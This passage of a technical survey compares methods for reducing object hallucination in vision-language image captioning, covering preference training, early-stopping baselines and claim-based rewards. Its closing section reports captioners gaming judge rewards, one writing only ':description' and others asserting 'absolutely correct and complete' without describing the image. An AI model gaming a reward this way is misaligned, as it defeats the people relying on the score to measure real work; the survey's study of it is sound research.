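LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated more than LLaVA-1.5-7B on both tests, and HA-DPO and POVID made little difference. RLAIF-V more than halved the hallucination rate on AMBER and reduced coverage by only about one point.

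Yang and colleagues attribute this to the source of the answers. They call an answer on-policy if the starting model gives it more than a negligible probability. RLAIF-V's pairs are on-policy because the model wrote both answers. A correction by GPT-4 or a person may be text the model would almost never write.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn an answer if the starting model gives it a probability near zero. Their argument is based on the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO. If the trained model gives such an answer a substantial probability, the log-ratio between the two probabilities becomes very large, and the penalty approaches infinity as the starting model's probability approaches zero.

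A language model gives every text some probability, so it can in principle learn a corrected answer that it would almost never write itself. Suppose the correction starts out $e^{40}$ times less probable than the model's own answer, a gap that 80 tokens can produce if each is slightly less likely. In the exact solution of the objective with $\beta = 0.1$, the two become equally probable if the correction's reward is 4 higher, since $4/0.1 = 40$. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 4 means that judges choose the correction 98% of the time, which is demanding but possible when the error is clear.

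A second difficulty is that training can almost stop while the model is still extremely unlikely to write the correction, because the DPO loss depends on how much the probabilities have changed, not on how large they are. Suppose the model's own answers have probabilities around $e^{-40}$ and a correction starts at $e^{-150}$. Raising the correction to $e^{-100}$ adds 50 to its log-ratio. That alone brings the margin to 5, where the pair's weight is below 0.01.

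Yang and colleagues found some direct support for this. In their test, plain DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of the tokens in 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily.

Their remedy is to make the corrected answers more probable before DPO. The model answers 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. They then use ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on the corrected answers and on good answers from RLAIF-V's data. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, so the penalty now measures distance from a model that already writes such answers.

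The 7-billion-parameter model had an AMBER Hal of 22.6% without the fine-tuning stage and 11.6% with it, at almost the same coverage. But the stage is also extra training on correct answers, which lowered the rate to 23.2% before DPO began. DPO then removed about 12 points, the same as it did without the stage, so this result supports the argument less strongly than it first appears to. The 13-billion-parameter model fits the argument better, because DPO removed 8.6 points after the fine-tuning stage and only 4.3 without it.

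In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V's human corrections of other models' answers, and 28.5% of its Object HalBench descriptions included an invented object. When they trained it on pairs it had written itself for the same prompts, the figure was 10.1%. Replacing the better answers in these pairs with the human-written versions raised the figure to 25.7%, even though the human-written versions were more accurate. Differences in style could also explain this result, since the replacement made the better answer recognisable by its wording.

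Preference training can also reduce hallucination without on-policy pairs. CLIP-DPO more than halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal score on AMBER by training it on captions from other models. Yu and colleagues found that training on pairs written by OmniLMM-12B reduced hallucination in four other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM-12B itself.

OPA-DPO has the lowest AMBER Hal in the table but also the lowest coverage, nearly four points below the untrained model's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has become slightly conservative and leaves out uncertain details. They report no human evaluation.

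### Pairs that change the image

On-policy pairs don't guarantee that a model learns to use the image, because it may still distinguish the answers by their wording. Bunny apparently did this when Wang and colleagues trained it without images.

Their method, mDPO, therefore adds pairs in which the answer is the same and only the image differs. The worse image $v'$ is a random crop that keeps less than 20% of the original. The extra loss is

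$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v',q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid v',q)}\right)$$

A model that ignores the image cannot lower this loss, because the two terms would always be equal. A third loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid v,q)})$, is an anchor that keeps the better answer from losing probability. Wang and colleagues trained each of two models on the same 10,000 pairs, once with plain DPO and once with mDPO.

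| | Object HalBench | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Plain DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| Plain DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Plain DPO improved neither model much on these tests. After mDPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated less and covered slightly more than before training, while Bunny lost eight points of coverage. Wang and colleagues call this loss minor, but it may account for part of Bunny's improvement. When experts compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench, they rated mDPO's as equal to or better than plain DPO's in 89% of cases. That supports mDPO for short answers, since few MMHal-Bench questions ask for a description.

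Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image loss does not follow from DPO's derivation. The quantity $Z$ no longer cancels when the images differ, so the gap between the rewards contains an extra term:

$$\beta\log Z(v,q) - \beta\log Z(v',q)$$

Earlier methods leave this term out without justification. The objection is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that the loss fails in practice. mDPO's results suggest that the loss works as a plain contrast between images.

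Their alternative, SymMPO, restores the cancellation by comparing answers for a single image at a time. For each image $v$, it uses CLIP vectors to find a similar image $v'$. The correct answers for the two images are $y$ and $y'$, respectively. The model learns to prefer $y$ to $y'$ for $v$, and $y'$ to $y$ for $v'$.

This design also prevents a model from succeeding on wording alone. Suppose one photograph shows a plate with a fork and the other a plate with a spoon. The sentence about the fork is the better answer in one comparison and the worse answer in the other. If training changes the two sentences' probabilities in the same way for both images, a margin of $m$ in the first comparison means $-m$ in the second. The total loss, $-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)$, is then smallest at $m=0$, where it is 1.39, the same as before training, so the model can lower the loss only by telling the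 photographs apart.

SymMPO also penalises any difference in size between the two margins and includes an anchor like mDPO's. Its 21,400 image-prompt pairs needed no commercial model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote a detailed caption of each image, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 used the caption to sort the claims in the model's answers into correct and incorrect ones. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a good answer from the correct claims and a bad one from the incorrect claims. An error in the caption can therefore end up in the good answer. Liu and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods on five hallucination benchmarks.

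V-DPO, from Xie and colleagues, creates its contrasting images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, often with unusual content for which language habits are a poor guide. It also changes the training objective using an idea from image generation called classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\pi(y\mid v,q) \propto \pi(y\mid q)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid v,q)}{\pi(y\mid q)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The fraction measures how much seeing the image raises the probability of $y$, and a $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerates that effect. Suppose an image shows a plate with a spoon beside it. Without the image, a model gives "fork" a probability of 0.4 and "spoon" 0.1. With the image, it gives them 0.3 and 0.2, so "fork" is still more likely. With $\gamma = 2$, "fork" gets 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.225 and "spoon" gets 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 before rescaling, so "spoon" becomes more likely. Xie and colleagues found that V-DPO learned particularly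 well from pairs with contrasting images.

### Rewarding the use of context

Ko and colleagues generalise the idea from images to any helpful context. Their training data include a correct written description next to each image. Let $m$ be the DPO margin with that description in the input and $m'$ the margin without it. If the model uses the description, $m$ should be larger than $m'$. Their loss rewards this directly:

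$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \lambda_c\log\sigma(m-m') - \lambda_u\log\sigma(m')$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second widens the gap between the two margins, and the third stops the model from widening it simply by doing worse without the description. The constants $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are between 0.3 and 0.5. Ko and colleagues used 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 12,000 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with an invented object.

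| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7 | 35.5 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| DPO without descriptions | 27.4 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| DPO with descriptions | 5.9 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| New loss | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

The abstract reports a 36% reduction for Qwen2-VL-2B. That is a drop from 2.5% to 1.6%, or about three descriptions out of 300, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from adding descriptions to the training input while keeping the ordinary DPO loss. This partly conflicts with the claim that DPO ignores the description. The margins may hardly respond to the description, but including it in training clearly changed what the models learned.

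Ko and colleagues also tried removing the image instead of the description in the second and third terms. Qwen2-VL-2B then had an invented object in 18.2% of its AMBER descriptions, slightly more than with ordinary DPO on the same data. They suggest that the image is too important to remove because a model without it has nothing to base its preference on. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against the idea that the new loss stops models from ignoring the image.

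Pairs also differ in how hard it is to tell the preferred response from the rejected one. *DA-DPO* (2026) proposes a low-cost form of preference training that accounts for this difficulty, also to reduce hallucination.

### Results on later models

Qwen2-VL-2B is a useful check because so much of this work relies on LLaVA-1.5. Before preference training, it invented far fewer objects than LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench, and the best trained versions still cut its rate by about 90%. Its rate on AMBER roughly halved. These are the strongest results here for a model later than LLaVA-1.5, but the model has only 2 billion parameters, and the main results don't include coverage or human ratings.

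Results for the same model suggest that whether a method appears to reduce hallucination can depend on the test. DPO without descriptions reduced invented objects on Object HalBench but raised AMBER Hal from 35.5% to 39.9%, even as AMBER's per-object rate fell from 6.2% to 4.2%. Longer descriptions would produce this pattern.

*ACPO* reports that standard DPO also slightly lowered the larger InternVL3-14B's score on questions about objects, while a modified loss raised it. Standard DPO therefore doesn't reliably reduce hallucination in newer models, and the results depend on both the preference pairs and the loss.

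### CIDEr before and after

These studies do not show whether preference training that makes captions more accurate also raises their CIDEr. The main results of RLHF-V, HA-DPO, RLAIF-V, mDPO, OPA-DPO and Ko and colleagues' method do not include CIDEr, while DiCO reports CIDEr but not hallucination. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure, and the HA-DPO row uses Yang and colleagues' re-test.

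| Training | Starting model | Invented objects, Object HalBench | CIDEr, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCO, pairs ranked by CIDEr | small captioner | – | 126.6 → 144.2 |
| DiCO, pairs ranked by PAC-S | small captioner | – | 126.6 → 89.1 |
| RLHF-V | Muffin-13B | 50.5% → 12.2% | – |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7% → 54.0% | – |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | – |
| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% → 35.7% | – |
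| OPA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7% → 13.0% | – |
| Ko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7% → 4.8% | – |

No row has both a CIDEr score and a hallucination figure, so the table cannot show whether the two change together under preference training. MOCHa slightly improved both, but it uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs.

CIDEr's length penalty is a good reason not to use it on long descriptions. Researchers could instead have each model write one-sentence captions for the COCO test images, score them with CIDEr and count the invented objects. Even then, CIDEr scores might change only because training on long answers had altered how the model words short ones.

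## Preference-trained models compared at equal object coverage

Several of the methods that reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B also reduced its coverage, so part of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. To find out how much, Lee compared the original model with four public preference-trained versions at equal coverage. The four differ in what chose or wrote the better answer in each training pair: an open model checking individual claims (RLAIF-V), an object detector (CHAIR-DPO), CLIP and the model's own probabilities (CSR), or GPT-4's corrections (HA-DPO).

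### Fewer errors and fewer objects

All five models described the same 500 COCO images in detail.

| | CHAIRi (%) | Distinct objects hallucinated (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.4 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 11.4 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 21.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 84 |

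The starting model's captions mentioned 3.2 kinds of object each, about 0.85 of them invented. RLAIF-V training reduced this to 2.2, about 0.16 of them invented, so it removed roughly two invented objects for every real one. For CSR, the ratio was closer to four invented for every three real.

None of the four preference-trained models improved F1 significantly. RLAIF-V came closest with a gain of 1.8 points, but it gained only 0.5 on a second set of 500 COCO images. CSR lost 2.0 points on the second set, a drop that chance would not easily explain.

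All four versions lost coverage, but this partly reflects how Lee chose them. Lee also tested POVID and left it out of the main study because its coverage was slightly higher than the starting model's. POVID improved CHAIRi by only 0.7 points, so it is not an example of a large reduction in hallucination at full coverage. OPA-DPO is missing because the test software could not load it reliably.

### Making the starting model stop earlier

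Before a model picks a token, it gives each one a raw score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Lee added a constant $b$ to the logit of the end token, the special token that ends the text. Under greedy decoding, the caption then ends at the first step where

$$\log \pi(\text{end} \mid v,q,y_{<t}) + b \;\ge\; \max_{w \ne \text{end}} \log \pi(w \mid v,q,y_{<t})$$

With $b = 2$, for example, the caption ends even if the most probable word is up to seven times as likely as the end token. The words before that point stay the same, so the result is the first part of the starting model's usual caption. One set of full captions is enough to work out the results for every positive $b$.

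Stopping early in this way does not improve the model's ability to recognise objects. Any fall in its hallucination rate comes from leaving out the end of the caption, where invented objects are more common. The early-stopping model is therefore a useful baseline. Lee raised $b$ until the starting model's coverage matched that of each trained version, then compared their hallucination rates. To avoid fitting $b$ to chance features of the test images, Lee chose it on half of them and compared the models on the other half, repeating this over several random splits.

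RLAIF-V training lowered CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%, a drop of 11.0 points. The starting model has a CHAIRi of 7.7% when stopped early at about the same object coverage as the trained model. Early stopping alone therefore accounts for 6.7 of the 11.0 points (61%), leaving 4.3 points.

| | Share of the gain from early stopping, COCO (two sets) | Points left at equal coverage, COCO (two sets) | Share, AMBER | Points left, AMBER |
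|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61%, 58% | 4.3, 5.0 | 20% | 3.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77%, 61% | 2.4, 4.6 | 64% | 1.6 |
| CSR | 86%, 74% | 1.3, 2.5 | 103% | −0.1 |
| HA-DPO | too uncertain | −1.5, 1.1 | too uncertain | −0.1 |

On COCO, stopping caption generation early reproduces between 58% and 86% of the gains of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR without any training. HA-DPO's gain was already small, and it is not measurable at equal object coverage.

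RLAIF-V does much better on AMBER, where early stopping accounts for only a fifth of its gain. Its coverage there fell by 1.8 points, so the starting model needs to stop only slightly earlier to match it. AMBER's lists include background and many objects outside COCO's 80 categories. RLAIF-V may have kept naming these while leaving out more of the objects that COCO counts.

### How solid the remaining gains are

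At equal coverage, the trained models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened captions and contain more object mentions. These extra mentions lower CHAIRi if they repeat correct objects. They do not lower CHAIRs, because a caption with an error still has that error after a correct object is repeated.

| | CHAIRs, trained (%) | CHAIRs, stopped early (%) | Words, trained | Words, stopped early |
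|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 14.8 | 22.4 | 93 | 52 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 14.0 | 18.6 | 78 | 48 |
| CSR | 21.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 49 |
| HA-DPO | 38.6 | 34.6 | 84 | 67 |

Multiplying CHAIRi by the number of object mentions gives the number of invented mentions per caption, which is about 0.34 for CSR and 0.29 for the starting model's shortened captions. By this measure CSR has no advantage over a starting model that stops early, and the 1.3-point CHAIRi advantage it keeps on this set seems to come from repeating correct objects. RLAIF-V keeps its advantage, with 0.19 invented mentions per caption against 0.35.

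There is also some direct evidence that RLAIF-V uses the image differently. Lee had each model score the starting model's captions and measured how much training had changed the log-probability of each object word. RLAIF-V training lowered this by 6.9 for invented objects and by 2.7 for real ones, a gap of 4.2. When the same captions were paired with the wrong picture, the gap shrank to 0.85, so most of the gap depended on what the picture showed. The other three versions had gaps below 0.6, and none separated real from invented objects better with the right picture than with a wrong one.

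The starting model may also be able to hallucinate less than it does with early stopping alone. With the prompt for a brief description, its CHAIRi was 11.5%, compared with 13.2% for detailed captions cut to the same coverage. The difference was within the range expected from chance on COCO but not on AMBER. Combining a brief prompt with early stopping might therefore reproduce more of the gain from training, but this combination was not tested in the study.

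These results come from one starting model from 2023, with one main prompt and greedy decoding. They cover objects only, not errors in numbers or positions. The shares also do not establish that training taught the models to stop early, and RLAIF-V writes slightly longer captions than the starting model.

### Why matching the length is not enough

An older way to compare hallucination rates more fairly is to use captions of equal length. *HallE-Control* (2023) noted that InstructBLIP hallucinated little partly because it averaged only 0.8 objects per sentence. When the paper held captions to about 100 words and nine objects, all the models it tested hallucinated about equally badly.

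The following year, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, turned this into a method called LeHaCE. They gave each of twelve models 25 different prompts for the same 256 COCO images. A change of prompt could take Gemini Pro Vision from 20 words to about 100. For each model, the average length under a prompt predicted CHAIRi well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99, so they fitted a straight line to the 25 points:

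$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i(\ell) = c + k\,\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the average length in words and $k$ measures how quickly errors accumulate. InstructBLIP's CHAIRi on this line is 2.4% at 20 words and 10.6% at 80. For LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, it is 7.2% and 10.5% at the same lengths. InstructBLIP is far more accurate in short captions but no better in long ones, and a single average would not show this. The method needs at least four or five prompts to give stable results.

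LeHaCE works well when models differ mainly in how much they write, but preference-trained models often write as much as before while naming fewer objects. When Lee used the end-token bias to match word counts instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced only 0 to 24% of the gain on COCO. RLAIF-V's captions were already longer than the starting model's, so the starting model's captions did not need shortening. At equal length, most or all of the gain would have looked like better accuracy. Lee did not run LeHaCE itself, which varies the prompt and might give somewhat different figures.

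### Why longer captions do not bring the objects back

If the trained models had merely learned to stop too soon, making them continue should restore their object coverage. Lee tested this by applying a negative bias, as low as −10, to the end token.

The extra text restored little of the lost coverage. When fewer than 5% of captions reached the 512-token limit, RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost coverage on COCO and 17% on AMBER, CHAIR-DPO recovered 9% and 24%, and CSR recovered 4% and 8%. On COCO, 94 to 96% of the object mentions in the extra text repeated a category that the caption had already named. For example, one RLAIF-V caption gained a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, though it had already mentioned the people and the cake.

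The evidence is strongest for CHAIR-DPO, whose captions grew from 78 to 117 words while the number of object categories rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. RLAIF-V's captions grew by five words, because even a bias of −10 rarely kept it from ending the text. This shows that it is hard to make RLAIF-V write more, but it is weaker evidence about what a much longer caption would contain.

HA-DPO behaved differently. It recovered 58% of its loss on COCO, but it had lost only 4.5 points.

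The starting model's caption of the same COCO image names about 47% of the object categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR misses. Training seems to have made these objects less likely to appear anywhere in the caption. The preference pairs would explain this, since neither CHAIR-DPO nor RLAIF-V favored answers for covering more objects.

### Training a model when to stop

Two other studies used training to change when models end their captions. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) suspected in *Less is More* that models hallucinate partly because their training captions describe details too small for the models to detect. Ordinary training lowers the probability of the end token wherever such a caption continues, even if the model can recognise nothing more in the image.

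The first experiment tested whether the image affects when LLaVA-1.5-7B ends a description. The model became more likely to stop when noise obscured the image, and less likely to stop when a second image was placed beside the first or the first 30 tokens of the text were hidden. It therefore appears to compare the text it has written with the image.

Their remedy changes one detail of ordinary training. At positions where the training caption continues, they leave the end token out of the calculation of the next token's probability:

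$$p(y_t) = \frac{e^{z_{y_t}}}{\sum_{j \ne \text{end}} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$. The loss then has no reason to push the end token down. At the actual end of the caption, training works as usual.

After one pass over LLaVA's 150,000 instruction examples, the captions were about a quarter shorter. CHAIRi fell from 15.4% to 11.3%, and coverage fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. Further ordinary training on the same data barely changed hallucination. Accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions also stayed the same, which is consistent with the model having learned when to stop rather than having become better at recognising objects.

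The result was less favourable for the older LLaVA-7B, whose coverage fell by 7.7 points while its CHAIRi fell by only 0.6. MiniGPT-v2's CHAIRi improved from 11.1% to 9.8% with no loss of coverage.

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, did the reverse with captioners fine-tuned on COCO, which usually stop after about ten words. After each caption, a training step lowered the probability of the end token the captioner had just produced. They continued until captions reached 60 tokens.

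| | Coverage, COCO (%) | CHAIRi, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with the language model OPT | 48.6 → 60.8 | 2.5 → 6.2 |
| BLIP-2 with the language model T5 | 43.8 → 60.8 | 2.4 → 7.3 |
| PaliGemma | 54.9 → 57.9 | 3.8 → 4.3 |

Coverage and hallucination rose together in all three. The higher hallucination rates may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted any object missing from COCO's short reference captions as hallucinated. Forbidding the end token, without training, produced strings of short captions and fragments. On one test set, GPT-4 rated the coherence of such text from the T5 version at 1.3 out of 5, compared with 3.3 after training.

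Writing longer captions increased object coverage a lot for these captioners but hardly at all for the preference-trained versions of LLaVA. This is probably because a ten-word caption leaves most of the scene undescribed, whereas CHAIR-DPO's captions were already 78 words long, though they still left objects out.

The same experiment is one of the few with results for both CIDEr and hallucination. On DCI, a test set with references of about 45 words, CIDEr rose from 1.7 to 12.0 for the OPT version, from 1.2 to 8.7 for the T5 version and from 0.9 to 5.4 for PaliGemma. All three hallucinated more on COCO after training. The longer captions were closer in length to the references, so they scored higher on CIDEr even as their error rate went up. On DOCCI, whose references average 136 words, CIDEr was at or near zero before and after training.

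### Methods applied while the model writes

Some methods change how a model generates text without changing its weights. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID favour words that become more likely when the model is given the real image. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to parts of the image, and CEI and AFTER edit its internal activations.

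Fazli and colleagues use the term risk suppression for lowering the error rate by making fewer claims. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs and coverage correlated at 0.73 across the methods, and the equivalent scores on AMBER correlated at 0.70. Each correlation is based on only seven points, the six methods and the unmodified model, so it could be due to chance. But the COCO correlations for the other two models were also positive, at 0.79 for InstructBLIP and 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5.

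For LLaVA-1.5-7B, early stopping provides a rough standard for judging whether a method reduces hallucination enough to justify the object coverage it loses, which a correlation does not show. The comparison is possible because these studies each used 500 COCO images and the same prompt or a similar task.

| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRi (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, smaller bias | 14.4 → 10.6 | 80.5 → 76.4 |
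| Early stopping, larger bias | 14.4 → 7.7 | 80.5 → 67.9 |
| Trained stopping decision | 15.4 → 11.3 | 77.1 → 74.3 |
| AFTER | 14.8 → 10.5 | 79.6 → 76.5 |
| CAAC | 14.8 → 12.1 | 79.6 → 74.4 |
| CEI | 14.8 → 9.5 | 79.6 → 68.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 14.4 → 3.4 | 80.5 → 68.4 |

The images differ between studies, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Of these methods, only RLAIF-V does clearly better than stopping the caption early. AFTER does almost exactly as well, and CAAC and CEI do worse. The table omits VCD and M3ID because they raised CHAIRi on this model.

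AFTER was one exception to the trade-off. On AMBER, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 7.4% to 6.4% and raised its coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%. But part of AFTER is trained on AMBER data, so this is a weak test of whether it improves recognition in general.

Fazli and colleagues also tested the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require looking at the image. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models. Lee found no significant change on MMStar in any of the four preference-trained versions. Neither approach seems to make the models better at interpreting images in general.

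### When saying less is right

A model should arguably omit objects it cannot make out. Yue and colleagues call the lost coverage "a beneficial compromise" because their model guesses less, and they have evidence for this. Of the 367 objects that the starting model named and the retrained one left out, 72% were hallucinations, compared with about 27% of all objects in the starting model's captions.

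Lee's data support the same argument for preference training. On the second COCO set, only 39 to 42% of the objects that the starting model named and RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR left out were really there. Suppose that naming a real object is worth one point to the reader and naming an invented one costs $c$ points. With a 40% chance of being right, naming the object is worthwhile only if

$$0.4 - 0.6\,c > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if } c < 0.67$$

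A reader would have to mind an invented object less than a missing one for these guesses to pay off.

An attempt to put the objects back shows what the lost coverage costs. For each image, Lee took the objects that only the starting model had named and kept those it had been fairly confident about. A program then added a sentence for each, such as "There is also a handbag in the image." This brought coverage to within one point of the starting model's. But only 41 to 45% of the added objects were in the picture, and the share of distinct objects that were hallucinated climbed steeply:

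| | Before adding objects (%) | After adding objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 7.6 | 25.0 |
| CSR | 12.2 | 25.8 |

The starting model's rate was 26.9%, so RLAIF-V kept a modest advantage at nearly full coverage, while the other two kept very little. Adding back only about half of the lost coverage worked better, giving RLAIF-V a rate of 12.1%, compared with 17.5% for the starting model stopped early at the same coverage. CHAIR-DPO did nearly as well as RLAIF-V. Some of the omitted objects are therefore worth naming, if a system can tell which ones they are.

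F1 gives precision and coverage equal weight, whereas a variant called F0.5 treats precision as twice as important. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for coverage, it is

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

On the second COCO set, F0.5 is 74.4 for the starting model, 85.1 for RLAIF-V, 85.0 for CHAIR-DPO, 81.9 for CSR and 78.5 for HA-DPO. For a reader who cares most about accuracy, all four trained models therefore write better captions than the starting model, even though their F1 scores hardly differ from its score. But stopping the starting model early, at 72% coverage, raises its F0.5 to 80.2, so anyone who accepts shorter captions can get much of the benefit without preference training.

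The argument for saying less justifies many of the omissions, but it does not show that the models recognize objects better. It also assumes that the omitted objects matter no more than the rest. CHAIR cannot test this because it counts a spoon and a person as one object each. The study includes no human ratings to show how readers weigh a missing object against an invented one. Lee suggests building preference pairs from captions with similar coverage, or rewarding a model for each object that a check confirms, so that training no longer favors omission by default.

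## Rewards that count both errors and omissions in long captions

RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO compare the two captions in a pair only by their errors, so training can favor captions that leave things out. Since 2025, several groups have trained captioners with rewards that also depend on what a caption covers. A language model or vision-language model checks the caption's content, so the exact wording matters much less than with CIDEr.

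### Scoring claims for accuracy and coverage

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, break captions into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. "A red bus is parked beside a building" contains at least two, that the bus is red and that it is beside a building. Their score, DCScore, has three steps:

1. A language model splits the generated caption into claims. Experts do the same for a detailed human reference caption.
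2. The language model marks which of the generated claims the reference states or implies.
3. GPT-4o looks at the image and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each generated claim is correct.

Let $P$ be the set of claims in the caption, $T$ the correct ones, $O$ the claims in the reference and $Q$ the claims that match the reference. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|Q| + |T \setminus Q|}{|O| + |T \setminus Q|}$$

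where $T \setminus Q$ is the set of correct claims that the reference lacks. These extra details raise the score, whereas in CIDEr they lower it. DCScore combines precision and recall into an F1 score, once for all claims and once for only those that describe the image, and averages the two.

Ye and colleagues tested DCScore against annotators' ratings of 500 captions by different models. DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.36 for METEOR, 0.35 for a score taken from RLAIF-V that looks only for errors, and 0.05 for CIDEr. The paper has a placeholder, "X", where the number of annotators should be, so it is unclear how many people rated the captions. With short COCO-style references in place of the detailed ones, DCScore's correlation was still 0.55, so most of its advantage over CIDEr seems to come from checking claims rather than from better references.

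DeCapBench applies DCScore to 400 images with very detailed human descriptions. Its ranking of 13 models correlated at 0.90 with a ranking from public votes on image descriptions.

The recall formula has a loophole, because adding true but trivial details to a caption raises its score. If the reference contains ten claims and a caption states five of them, recall is 0.5. Adding ten trivial details raises it to 0.75, and adding a hundred raises it to 0.95.

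### Training on both terms

FeedQuill, the training method in the same paper, uses a simpler pair of measures. Models write several captions for each image, and a group of open vision-language models checks every claim. The captions are then compared to make two sets of preference pairs. In one set, the preferred caption has a larger share of correct claims, and in the other it has more claims, correct or not. Ye and colleagues train a separate reward model on each set, then use PPO to train the captioner on the sum of the two rewards.

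The second measure is a count and not a recall, since it compares the caption with nothing. It is there because a caption with a single correct claim would otherwise get a perfect score. DeCapBench scores show what happens when one of the rewards is missing:

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Share of correct claims only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
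| Number of claims only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

Rewarding accuracy alone barely improved the captions, and rewarding quantity alone made them much worse. Training with both rewards cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 47.8% to 5.1%. Training on CSR's preference pairs cut it to 15.7% but slightly lowered the DeCapBench score, to 23.70. That fits Lee's finding that CSR's captions lost much of their coverage.

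Ye and colleagues also say that FeedQuill reduced hallucinations on MMHal-Bench by a relative 40.5%. The figure matches the relative rise in the model's average grade, from 1.85 to 2.60 out of 6, but that rise does not mean the model produced 40.5% fewer hallucinations. The new average is still below the benchmark's threshold of 3.

The strongest model, based on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, scored 55.65 on DeCapBench, ahead of GPT-4o's 53.44. But DeCapBench checks claims much as the training reward does, and the main results include no human ratings of the trained models' captions.

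Two later papers keep the two goals separate. *BalCapRL* (2026) computes precision and recall directly, without training reward models. It counts a claim as correct only if the claim refers to something a person could point to in the image, so remarks about the mood of a scene earn no reward. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards completeness and correctness separately.

### Problems with a single overall grade

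A simpler approach is to have a vision-language model grade each caption as a whole. Three papers from 2026 tried this for comparison with their own methods, and each found a different problem.

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write captions with two different judges. One judge, UnifiedReward, favoured short captions, and the captioner ended up writing only ":description". Yang and colleagues attribute this to the many short captions in that judge's training data. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as its own judge, the captioner produced long passages only loosely connected to the image.

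In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested a reward in which a judge compared each caption with a reference and gave it an overall grade from 0 to 10. The 2- and 3-billion-parameter captioners learned to call the description "absolutely correct and complete" without describing anything. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the 3-billion-parameter model's captions beat those of its starting model in only 7.8% of comparisons. The same reward worked well for a 7-billion-parameter captioner, which won 67.2%.

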